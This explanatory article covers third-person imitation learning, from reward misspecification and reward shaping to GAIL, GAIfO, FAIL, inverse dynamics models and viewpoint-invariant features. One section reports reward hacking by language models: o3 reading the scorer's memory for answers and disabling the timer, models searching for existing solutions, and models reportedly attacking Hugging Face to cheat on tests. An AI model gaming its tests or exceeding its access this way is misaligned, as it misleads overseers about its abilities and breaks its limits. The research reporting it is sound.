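# Third-person imitation learning: learning a task by watching others when its reward is hard to specify

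## Why reward functions are hard to write, and what demonstrations offer instead

Third-person imitation learning is a family of methods for training a robot or software agent (the learner) on a task by showing it recordings of someone else (the demonstrator) doing the task. The recordings are made from a bystander's viewpoint. They usually leave out the demonstrator's motor commands or muscle movements, and they don't specify how the demonstrator's postures correspond to the learner's. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever (2017) stated the problem in this form in *Third-Person Imitation Learning*, inspired by how people routinely learn skills by watching others.

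Third-person imitation learning grew out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A reward function produces the score by assigning a number to each state or action, and training increases the total. Stadie and colleagues count the need to write this function among the major weaknesses of reinforcement learning, because the behaviour that maximises it has to be exactly the behaviour its writer had in mind.

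### A kitchen robot as a decision process

*Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Singla and Weinberger, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot learning to chop vegetables. To train it by reinforcement learning, an engineer first describes the job as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task. The states are the situations the robot can be in, described by details such as the angles of its joints, the position of the knife and what remains of the carrot. The actions are the commands it can send to its motors. The transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a), give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The starting distribution gives the probability of each state the robot might begin in. The reward function, r(s, a), assigns a number to taking action a in state s.

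A policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which the robot picks its next action from what it observes. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later points worth less than earlier ones. At γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point earned now.

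The engineer has to include everything they care about in the reward function r, since nothing else in the model defines the robot's task. Klein and colleagues call assigning rewards to each low-level movement and each vegetable "tedious if not infeasible".

### The outcome and its stand-ins

When a robot has chopped a carrot well, the pieces are even, nobody is hurt, and the tomato next to it is still whole. A cook can see this at a glance, but no sensor on the robot measures it, so the engineer uses a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in such as the number of separate pieces the camera detects. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, describe the same substitution in recommender systems, where the operator would like to maximise users' well-being but cannot measure it, and so maximises clicks or watch time instead.

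Sometimes the outcome is easy to check, but the check comes too late. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal square in a small grid world. With a reward only at the goal, the agent succeeded in 2.3% of episodes at the end of training, because an agent that starts out moving at random almost never gets that far. Adding hand-written bonuses for the steps along the way, which engineers call reward shaping, raised the success rate to 100%.

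Proxies and bonuses share a weakness, which is that the best-scoring behaviour may be one that nobody wanted. Imagine a boat race. The boat can circle in a lagoon and collect 1 point every 5 steps for ever, or it can cross the finish line at step 20 for 15 points, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.99:

- Circling is worth γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + γ¹⁵ + … = γ⁵ / (1 − γ⁵) ≈ 19.4.
- Finishing is worth 15 × γ²⁰ ≈ 12.3.

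So the optimal policy is to circle, and an algorithm that learns to circle has made no mistake. A finishing prize of 24 points would make finishing optimal, as would a discount factor of 0.95, which reduces the value of circling to 3.4 and of finishing to 5.4. But at a discount factor of 0.85, circling is again worth more, 0.8 against 0.6, because the finish line is too far off to count for much. These fixes are easy only because the designer of a toy problem can list both behaviours in advance.

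OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect whether the agent finished the race. Instead, the agent went in a large circle in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

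DeepMind (2020) treats the case as a failure of reward shaping, in which targets meant to guide the player round the course changed which policy was optimal. Designers can add bonuses without changing the optimal policy by giving each state a potential Φ(s), roughly a guess at how promising it is, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. When these bonuses are summed with discounting over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel and only those at the start and end remain, so driving in circles earns nothing extra. The optimal policy is still only as good as the original reward, which the designer has to get right.

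*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proves a limit on when an imperfect proxy reward is safe to maximise. Two reward functions are "unhackable" if no change of policy raises the expected return under one while lowering it under the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two functions is constant, and a constant reward teaches the learner nothing. Useful unhackable pairs can exist over narrower sets of policies, so a proxy's safety depends on which policies the learner can reach.

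### More capable agents, same proxy

Pan and colleagues tested that dependence in four simulated environments: highway traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards across these environments. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some substituted one measure for another, and some measured the right thing over too small an area. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and scored them on a separate "true" reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude, and in some environments they also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions, or the quality of their observations.

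In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents improved on the proxy. In four of those five, it fell suddenly once the networks reached a certain size. In the highway case, for example, the true goal was short commutes and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge an on-ramp car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the cars on the main road far outnumbered those waiting to merge, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

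In most of the environments, the proxy and true reward correlated positively even under the trained policies, so checking the correlation beforehand would have reassured a designer. Four of the nine proxies did no harm, and one of the five harmful cases rests on a debatable choice. In the insulin simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment, but many patients would put their health risk ahead of cost. The study shows that ordinary proxies can fail abruptly under a stronger optimiser, but not how often they fail outside these nine cases.

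### What designers do in practice

When a reward function doesn't work, most people edit it and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function. They then asked whether a reward designed this way suits the task itself or only the algorithm it was tried on.

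In the Hungry Thirsty task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It scores a point for every step on which it is not hungry, over 200 steps. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns at random with probability 0.1 per step. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Researchers trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real task. When they changed only the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. A smaller test with 107 functions and four learning algorithms gave similar results, and one function that worked very well with one algorithm produced almost no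 learning with another.

They also gave thirty participants an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, with a cash bonus for the best agents. The original sparse score would have worked well as a reward, but 97% of participants shaped it. Of the final reward functions, 53% were invalid; that is, in at least one layout of the grid, the best policy under the reward was not the best policy for the task. Of the 22 people who had tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning they had discarded a function that did far better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm. With the same algorithm, one participant's discarded function scored 138,092 and the submitted one scored 1,031.

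The invalid rewards failed for the same reason as in the boat example. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations from best to worst and assigned numbers to match. One of them gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, which is better than being both. Because reward adds up over time, the best policy under that function was to stand at the water and drink forever. Only 30% of the participants mentioned accumulation.

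Thirty people in one grid world is limited evidence, and "expert" overstates the expertise of a group that was mostly students, seven of them undergraduates. Still, the task had only four numbers to set and a known right answer, and writing a reward function for a robot with a knife leaves far more room for error.

### Current models and their test suites

The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, but more capable agents also game their rewards. Developers now train large language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a suite of automatic tests supplies a reward that is about as precise as rewards get. The models still game it, even though they can recognize what their users want.

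*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an early detailed account of reward hacking. When asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, OpenAI's o3 model wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the answer, returned it, and disabled the timer. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. Such behaviour appeared in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and was more than 43 times as common on another, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function in the second set, though those tasks may also have been harder.

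Asking for better behaviour did little to reduce reward hacking. METR ran twenty trials per prompt on one task, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the reward hacking rates: 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, and 95% with a request to use only the methods the designer likely intended. The difference between 80% and 95% is three runs, too few to show that the last request made the problem worse, but neither request lowered the rate.

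Models in 2026 still cheat, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports how much this can distort measurements of their abilities. METR estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR (2026) detected more cheating from that model than from any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every coding model tested searched for an existing solution when it should have worked one out, mostly on the hard problems. Rogero also lists a July 2026 episode in which OpenAI models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

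As METR points out, a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score, so these results are indirect evidence of what training reinforced. The rates also come from such different tasks that *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against pooling them. The survey does cite one comparison closer to a controlled test, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and a sibling model with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. Rogero finds that studies disagree on whether more capable models game rewards more often, but agree more that the exploits are getting more sophisticated.

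### Letting a language model write the reward

Language models might write better reward functions than people do, and several systems already use them for this. According to *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), Text2Reward turns a goal stated in ordinary language into Python reward code, with a person in the loop; Eureka adds an evolutionary search over many candidate functions; and REvolve uses human feedback to put people's tacit knowledge into code. All three rely on either extensive search or human judgement.

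To see what happens without that support, Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a shaping reward in a single attempt, then trained agents on it with ten random seeds per task.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Up to three revisions | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal (8×8 grid) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Corridor with a locked room | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
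| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The percentages are success rates at the end of training. In the key-and-door task, a single attempt helped a lot on average, but results varied enormously between seeds. In the lava task, it did worse than no shaping. One of the functions the language model generated gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent collected a high total by walking in circles, like the boat in CoastRunners, and finished the task only about 5% of the time.

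Haiku 4.5 is a small model and no longer recent. The researchers repeated part of the comparison with Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and gave every model a fuller description of the environment and a list of common mistakes from the start. Mistakes about how the environment worked then disappeared, so part of the early unreliability came from prompts that lacked this information. The advantage of revision varied by task and model, and none of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Results look worse in medicine, where *medR* (2026) found reward code from several language models "consistently suboptimal" for clinical treatment problems, although that paper was promoting a rival method.

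The revisions in the table depended on knowing how often the agent succeeded at the real task. After each short training run, the system compared this success rate with the agent's total reward, and gave a warning when the reward was high but the success rate was low. That works in a grid world, where the program can check whether the agent reached the goal. It does not help the engineer, because nothing in the kitchen measures a good chop.

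### Showing the task

OpenAI listed demonstrations first among its possible remedies for the boat's behavior. Nearly every human player tries to finish the course, so an agent that imitates human players will try to finish it too, and nobody has to work out how many points finishing is worth. The designer conveys their knowledge by example, which is how people have always taught each other to chop vegetables.

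Researchers use demonstrations in two main ways. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to give the demonstrator's action in each of the demonstrator's states. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour would be optimal, then trains a policy on that reward, although many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. In their classic form, both methods need first-person demonstrations, which are recordings in the learner's own observation space, often with the actions the learner should take. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical way of making one, in which a person moves the robot's arm through the task by hand while the robot logs its joint angles as states and its joint torques as actions.

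A third-person demonstration is a recording of another agent from a viewpoint other than the learner's, usually without the agent's actions. Stadie and colleagues define the learning problem with two MDPs, one for the demonstrator and one for the learner. The learner receives sequences of states from a demonstrator who acts optimally under an unknown reward, and it must find a policy that is optimal in its own MDP. The two MDPs can differ in up to four ways, and the survey by Burnwal and colleagues sorts most of these differences by which part of the MDP changes.

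| Gap | What differs | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Missing actions | The recording contains s₀, s₁, s₂, … but not a₀, a₁, a₂, … | The video shows the knife come down and not the force in the cook's wrist |
| Viewpoint | The same scene produces different observations | The camera stands across the counter, and the robot looks down from above its own gripper |
| Body | States and actions themselves differ, and the transitions with them | The cook has five fingers and the robot has two |
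| Dynamics | States and actions match, but the same action leads somewhere else | Another robot of the same model has a weaker motor and cuts more slowly |

The gaps can occur separately. With a video of an identical robot filmed from the side, the learner has to deal only with the missing actions and the different viewpoint. "Imitation from observation" is the wider term for learning from recordings without actions, whether or not the viewpoint matches. Burnwal and colleagues note that even two robots of the same make will have a dynamics gap because of mechanical faults, a low battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load. A demonstration recorded on one of them may include a speed the other cannot reach.

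Viewpoint also matters because a camera can miss things. Klein and colleagues point out that a side view shows how the cook moves the knife, while a front view shows where the fingers are, and a learner needs both.

These gaps make a single third-person demonstration less useful than a first-person one, but third-person demonstrations are easier to collect. A first-person demonstration requires the robot, a person who can operate it and instruments to log every command, and it has to be recorded again when the robot changes. Nobody can guide a robot by the arm if it is too large, too fast or not yet built. Stadie and colleagues call first-person demonstrations "outright impossible to obtain" in many situations. A third-person demonstration requires only a camera and someone who is already doing the task. The same footage can be used to train many different robots, and people have already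 posted videos of most household tasks online, though none of these include a log of motor commands.

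## Imitating behaviour when the actions are not recorded

The missing actions are the easiest gap to study alone. Suppose a second robot of the same model has already chopped the carrot, and we have a recording of its joint angles and camera images but not its motor commands. The learner has the same body and the same view, so it can compare its own states directly with the recorded ones.

Behavioural cloning cannot directly use a recording without actions, because it is supervised learning with the demonstrator's actions as labels. It trains the policy π to give high probability to the demonstrator's action aₜ in each state sₜ by minimising the average of −log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the recording, and this loss cannot be computed without aₜ.

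Cloned policies are fragile even when the actions are recorded. If a policy has a 1% chance at each step of leaving the demonstrated path, it has a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 steps. The recording contains no examples of how to act off that path, so one mistake tends to lead to others. Burnwal and colleagues point out that enough demonstrations can fix this, but they are expensive to collect.

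### Training against a discriminator

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) addresses these compounding errors by comparing the learner's overall behaviour with the demonstrator's, rather than comparing individual decisions. GAIL still needs recorded actions, but the version without actions differs from it in only one way.

They describe behaviour by its occupancy measure, which is how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

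ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) × [ P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + … ]

Each policy has a unique occupancy measure, so a learner that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure has copied the demonstrator's policy. Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning, if it can choose any reward function, also produces a policy with exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. An algorithm can therefore try to match the occupancy measure directly, without first recovering a reward function.

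An exact match is the wrong target when the recording is finite, because most state-action pairs never appear in it and the learner would have to avoid them all. GAIL uses a softer comparison, borrowed from a technique for generating realistic images, and repeats four steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy and records the state-action pairs it goes through.
2. A discriminator D, which is a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, trains on these pairs and the demonstrator's. Training pushes its output towards 1 for the learner's pairs and towards 0 for the demonstrator's.
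3. Each of the learner's pairs earns a reward of −log D(s, a), which is high when the pair looks like the demonstrator's.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy slightly to increase this reward.

Suppose the robot spends 30% of its time holding the knife still above the carrot, and the demonstrator only 10%. The best possible discriminator outputs the robot's share of the total, 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, so the reward is −log 0.75 ≈ 0.29. If the robot spends 10% of its time pushing the knife down and the demonstrator 30%, the output is 0.25 and the reward is about 1.39. The robot therefore learns to hover less and push more. Once the two occupancy measures agree, the output is 0.5 everywhere and every pair earns the same reward. The discriminator then carries no information about chopping, so an engineer could not reuse it as a reward function for another robot.

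Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations from agents that they had trained on each task's own reward function. The learner almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance without ever receiving that reward. On the hardest task, a running humanoid, GAIL equalled the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning did better on one task, in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL needed about as much practice as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward. That much practice is easy to run in a simulator, but a physical robot learning to cut carrots would use up a lot of them.

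### Why the discriminator needs pairs of states

A recording without actions cannot supply the state-action pair (s, a). In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (GAIfO), Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) replaced it with (s, s′), a state and the state that follows it, and kept the rest of the training loop the same. The learner still chooses and records its own actions, but the comparison ignores them. They reasoned that the learner should have the same effect on the world as the demonstrator, whichever actions it uses.

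Giving the discriminator single states is simpler but can fail badly on repetitive tasks such as walking. Suppose four states form a ring, numbered 1 to 4 clockwise, and every walker starts in a random one. The demonstrator always steps clockwise. The table gives the output of the best possible discriminator on data from each of three learners.

| Learner | Time in each state | Transitions | Output from single states | Output from pairs |
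|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps clockwise | 25% | 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steps anticlockwise | 25% | 1→4, 4→3, 3→2, 2→1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stands still | 25% | 1→1, 2→2, 3→3, 4→4 | 0.5 | 1 |

A discriminator that receives single states gives all three learners the same reward, so a learner that never moves gains nothing by starting to move. If the discriminator receives pairs of consecutive states instead, the wrong transitions get no reward. When an anticlockwise learner steps clockwise one time in ten, the discriminator's output on those clockwise steps is 0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 0.09 and the reward is about 2.4, so the learner soon switches to moving clockwise.

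A state has to include everything that matters for the next move, including speed, which a single image doesn't show. So when learning from images, Torabi and colleagues gave the discriminator three consecutive frames and the policy four. Their learner did worse than the demonstrator, which had access to exact positions and speeds, but about as well as an agent trained from images on the true reward, so the gap may come from using images rather than from the missing actions.

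### What the missing actions cost

On the ring, a pair of states identifies the action, because only one action leads from state 1 to state 2. If the walker could also move one place clockwise by jumping, the recording would no longer show whether the demonstrator walked or jumped.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, worked out exactly how much this ambiguity costs. They measure the difference between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Writing π for the learner and E for the demonstrator, their result is:

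KL( ρ_π(s, a) ‖ ρ_E(s, a) ) = KL( ρ_π(s, s′) ‖ ρ_E(s, s′) ) + KL( ρ_π(a | s, s′) ‖ ρ_E(a | s, s′) )

The left side is the mismatch that a learner with recorded actions can reduce. The first term on the right is the mismatch in transitions, which a learner can reduce without recorded actions. The last term, the "inverse dynamics disagreement", measures how differently the two agents choose among actions that produce the same transition.

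The proof writes the frequency of a triple (s, a, s′) in two ways, as ρ(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) and as ρ(s, s′) ρ(a | s, s′), and compares the learner's triples with the demonstrator's using each. In the first form, the transition probabilities T cancel if both agents share them, which leaves the divergence over state-action pairs. The second form splits the same divergence into two terms, one for the state pairs (s, s′) and one for the actions given those pairs. Because the cancellation requires shared dynamics, the result does not cover a learner that cannot reproduce the demonstrator's transitions.

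Suppose the demonstrator on the ring walks 90% of the time and jumps 10%, while the learner does each half the time. Their transitions match, so the first term is zero. The last term is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51, and GAIfO does not reduce it.

Whether that matters depends on the task. If the aim is only to go round the ring, the learner has lost nothing. If jumping drains the battery, the demonstrator's preference for walking was part of doing the task well, and the recording leaves it out. Similarly, a cook can hold a carrot lightly or very tightly, but if the carrot stays still either way, the recorded positions will be the same.

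In a small grid world, Yang and colleagues varied the number of actions that produced each move. GAIL and GAIfO scored the same when each move had only one action, and the gap between them grew as the number of actions increased. They then added terms to GAIfO that reward the learner for keeping its states and actions varied, because they could show that this variety limits the last term. They compared the methods on simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a four-legged "ant".

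| Discriminator's input | Double pendulum | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single states | 1,089 | 1,023 | 2,897 | −5,062 |
| Pairs of states (GAIfO) | 4,241 | 1,021 | 3,955 | −1,415 |
| Pairs of states, with variety terms | 9,360 | 3,301 | 5,699 | 2,800 |
| States and actions (GAIL) | 9,175 | 3,250 | 6,279 | 5,509 |
| *Demonstrator's score* | 9,319 | 3,646 | 5,989 | 5,747 |

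The variety terms closed the whole gap to GAIL on the double pendulum and the hopper, about three quarters of it on HalfCheetah and about 60% on the ant. But they contain no information about which actions the demonstrator preferred, and variety also helps an agent explore, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the missing actions. GAIfO also does much worse in this comparison than Torabi and colleagues' results suggest. They found it comparable to GAIL on the tasks they tried, including the hopper, where it scores less than a third as much as GAIL here.

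### A guarantee, and its price

None of these experiments shows how much data a learner needs in general. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, gave the first guarantee on this for learning without recorded actions. Their algorithm, FAIL (Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning), learns a separate policy for each time step, in order from first to last. At each step, it keeps the earlier policies fixed and chooses a new one so that a discriminator can barely distinguish the states the learner reaches next from those the demonstrator reached at the same point.

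Let H be the number of steps, K the number of actions, and C(π) the expected cost of a policy, where the cost is at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, FAIL finds a policy for which

C(π) − C(π_E) ≤ H²ε + H²ε_B

after a number of practice runs that grows roughly as (HK/ε²) log(|Π||F|/δ). Here |Π| and |F| are the numbers of policies and discriminators that the algorithm can choose from at each step. The number of demonstrations needed also grows as 1/ε². The number of possible states doesn't appear anywhere, which is what makes the result relevant to camera images, since a robot almost never sees exactly the same image twice.

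The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The demonstrator and learner act in the same decision process, with a finite set of actions.
- The cost depends only on the final state.
- The available policies include the demonstrator's own.
- The available discriminators include the demonstrator's value function, which gives the expected final cost from each state.

The remaining term, ε_B, measures how well the discriminators at one step can represent what those at the next step would predict under the demonstrator's policy. A richer set of discriminators reduces this term, but more data does not. However, Sun and colleagues proved that an unlimited set is useless, because it can separate any two samples that don't overlap, even if both come from the same policy. The term is zero in some special cases, such as when the demonstrator will take over for one step whenever asked.

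The bound is far too loose for estimating how many practice runs a task needs. For a task with 50 steps and 5 actions, reducing H²ε to 0.1 requires ε = 0.00004, which makes HK/ε² about 156 billion practice runs, before including the logarithm. In simulation, however, FAIL learned a 50-step reaching task well from a million training samples.

The assumption about cost also limits what the guarantee covers. On the ring with a random start, clockwise and anticlockwise walkers have the same distribution over states at every time step, so FAIL cannot tell them apart. The guarantee still holds, because any cost on the final state is the same on average for both. But it doesn't cover a task such as "go clockwise" unless the engineer redefines the state to include the previous position.

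Sun and colleagues also proved that one recording can greatly reduce the practice a learner needs. In a binary tree with 20 levels and a prize at one of its 524,288 endpoints, an agent that learns by trial and error has to search the endpoints. A learner with a recording of the route can try either action at each fork and switch if it lands in the wrong place, which takes at most 19 trials. It reaches the prize without receiving a reward. Real tasks are rarely this extreme, but the key-and-door agent that almost never reached its goal had a milder version of the same problem.

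FAIL clearly beat a version of GAIL that did not use actions on two tasks that gave a reward only for reaching a target, though its advantage shrank on longer tasks. That version's discriminator received single states, the design that fails on the ring, so the comparison is weak evidence of how FAIL would do against GAIfO.

### Filling in the actions

The other approach is to guess the missing actions and then clone as usual. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018), the learner first moved at random and recorded each state, action and next state (s, a, s′). It used these triples to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates P(a | s, s′), the probability of each action given the states before and after it. The learner then used the model to label each transition in the demonstration with the most likely action, and cloned the labelled demonstration.

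This method needs much less practice than GAIL. The random phase took 2,000 steps for a toy car on a hill and 500,000 for the ant, and GAIL needed at least 40 times as many to do equally well. All of the practice can happen before anyone records a demonstration. For the reaching arm, the model used only the arm's joints, not the target, so the learner could reuse it for a new target without more practice.

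An inverse dynamics model depends on the policy that generated its training data. By Bayes' rule, P(a | s, s′) is proportional to T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s), where π is that policy. Sun and colleagues object that the right model for labelling a demonstration would therefore need the demonstrator's actions, which were not recorded.

Inferring the missing actions can go wrong when moves don't always go as intended. Suppose an agent moves around a ring, and one step in ten goes the opposite way from the one it intended. A learner that explores at random finds that 90% of its anticlockwise moves came from anticlockwise commands, so its model labels anticlockwise steps as deliberate. The demonstrator always tries to go clockwise but slips 10% of the time, and the model labels each slip as an anticlockwise command. The policy cloned from these labels then copies the slips as if they were choices. If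 only one action can produce each transition, both this problem and the last term in Yang and colleagues' equation disappear.

Random movement also rarely takes the learner where the demonstrator goes. A robot that moves its arm at random will seldom pick up a knife, so it learns little about cutting. Torabi and colleagues address this by running the cloned policy, retraining the model on what happens, and repeating. This improved results but required more practice. With five demonstrations, the ant needed roughly 600,000 further steps even at the lowest setting. Yang and colleagues object that the method is circular, because the learner can't have the best model until it has the best policy.

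Experiments haven't shown which approach is better. Torabi and colleagues found that cloning with inferred actions did very well on the double pendulum and poorly on the hopper. In Yang and colleagues' tests, it scored 80 on the double pendulum, compared with the demonstrator's 9,319, but beat GAIfO on the hopper, HalfCheetah and the ant. Because the two groups' results differ so much, they probably depend on the implementation as much as on the idea.

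### From Minecraft to screen recordings

In OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) avoided the exploration problem by paying people to supply the actions. They used Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things, which has an enormous supply of online videos. Contractors played while software logged their keys and mouse movements. An inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of this play identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy on recordings it had not trained on.

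The model's job was much easier than a player's because it could look at frames both before and after an action, and it only had to work out what someone did, not what they would want to do next. Baker and colleagues estimate that it needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloned policy trained on the same recordings. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of data would have been enough.

The videos were recordings of players' screens, so they showed nearly the same view the agent would have. The researchers collected about 270,000 hours of video and kept about 70,000, after removing segments with overlays such as logos or the player's face, and footage from other devices or game modes. They used their model to label the actions in the remaining video, then trained a policy on it by behavioural cloning.

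The policy learned to chop trees and sometimes to make a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds. It made 0.19 tables per hour, while the contractors made 5.44. After further cloning on recordings of contractors building houses, that rate increased 213-fold and the policy began making stone tools.

The best-known result, the first agent to make a diamond pickaxe, also required reinforcement learning. The researchers still had to write the reward function by hand, with points for each item on the way to the pickaxe. The agent succeeded in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 12% for human players given the same goal. An agent that started from scratch with the same reward function got almost no reward because it lacked the skills the first agent had learned from videos.

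More recent projects apply the same method to ordinary computer use, where a recording shows the same screen the learner will see. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) trains a vision-language model to find clicks, drags, scrolls and typing in unlabelled screen videos. *Watch and Learn* (2025) infers the action between two successive screenshots, including where the user clicked and what they typed. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, which was trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings. The collection is over 150 times the size of the Minecraft set. An inverse dynamics model labelled the videos. FDM-1 can carry out sequences of steps in design software and can also drive a real car.

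*Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026), which studied the racing game Trackmania, warns that high overall labelling accuracy can hide failures on rare actions. If a driver brakes in 2% of frames, a model that never detects braking is still 98% accurate on that key, and a policy cloned from its labels will never learn to brake. Checking each key separately would catch this.

Some researchers hope that desktop recordings will help robots too. *D2E* (2025) uses a single inverse dynamics model for many games to label YouTube gameplay as training data for later transfer to robots. *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (2026) has the same aim but relies on recorded human inputs, and uses inverse dynamics models only for supporting checks. A cook's hand and a robot's gripper do not share a set of actions in the way that computer users share the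 keys of a keyboard. Most robotics work therefore infers "latent" actions, as *Pixels to Play* (2025) notes. These are learned codes for whatever changed between one frame and the next.

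## Learning features that hide the viewpoint

GAIfO can learn from images when the demonstrator's and learner's cameras share a viewpoint. If the viewpoints differ, the discriminator can tell the two sets of images apart without using the behaviour.

Stadie and colleagues moved the camera in a simulated task where an arm reaches for a target, which changed the background from mostly grey to about 30% black. A discriminator can then identify the learner's frames with perfect accuracy by checking for black pixels. It outputs 1 for every one of these frames, whether the arm is touching the target or pointing away from it, so the reward of −log D is always zero and the learner can't use it to improve.

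A much smaller change in viewpoint can still make imitation much worse. In *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, Cetin and Celiktutan (2021) trained an arm from images with an ordinary discriminator. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, the arm scored 0.988 with identical cameras and 0.200 with one camera tilted by 14.1 degrees.

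Burnwal and colleagues describe two main responses to this problem. Some researchers translate the demonstration into the learner's view. Others look for features (numbers computed from an image) that are the same from either viewpoint, and train the discriminator on those.

### Training features to hide the domain

An agent's domain is its body, its surroundings and the camera that films it. Stadie and colleagues wanted features that show whether an agent is doing the task well but not which domain it is in. They split the discriminator into three neural networks:

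- The feature extractor turns an image oₜ into a list of numbers, σₜ.
- The expertise classifier takes σₜ and σₜ₊₄, the features of two frames four steps apart, and estimates the probability that they show an expert.
- The domain classifier takes σₜ alone and estimates the probability that the image comes from the demonstrator's domain.

The expertise classifier gets two frames because skill is hard to judge from a single image. If a point that should move to a target is still far away, it may have a bad policy or may just have started far away.

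Formally, the features should have zero mutual information with the domain d. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(σ; d) = H(d) − H(d | σ)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If half of the images come from each domain, H(d) is 1 bit, and features that fully reveal the domain contain that whole bit. Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so the method uses the domain classifier as a proxy. If a well-trained classifier does no better than chance, the features contain little information about the domain.

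Each classifier has a loss, which is −log of the probability it gave to the correct label. Call these losses L_exp and L_dom. The two classifiers each train to lower their own loss, while the feature extractor trains to lower

L_exp − λ L_dom

so it improves when expertise is easy to read from the features and the domain is hard to read. The weight λ sets how much the domain counts.

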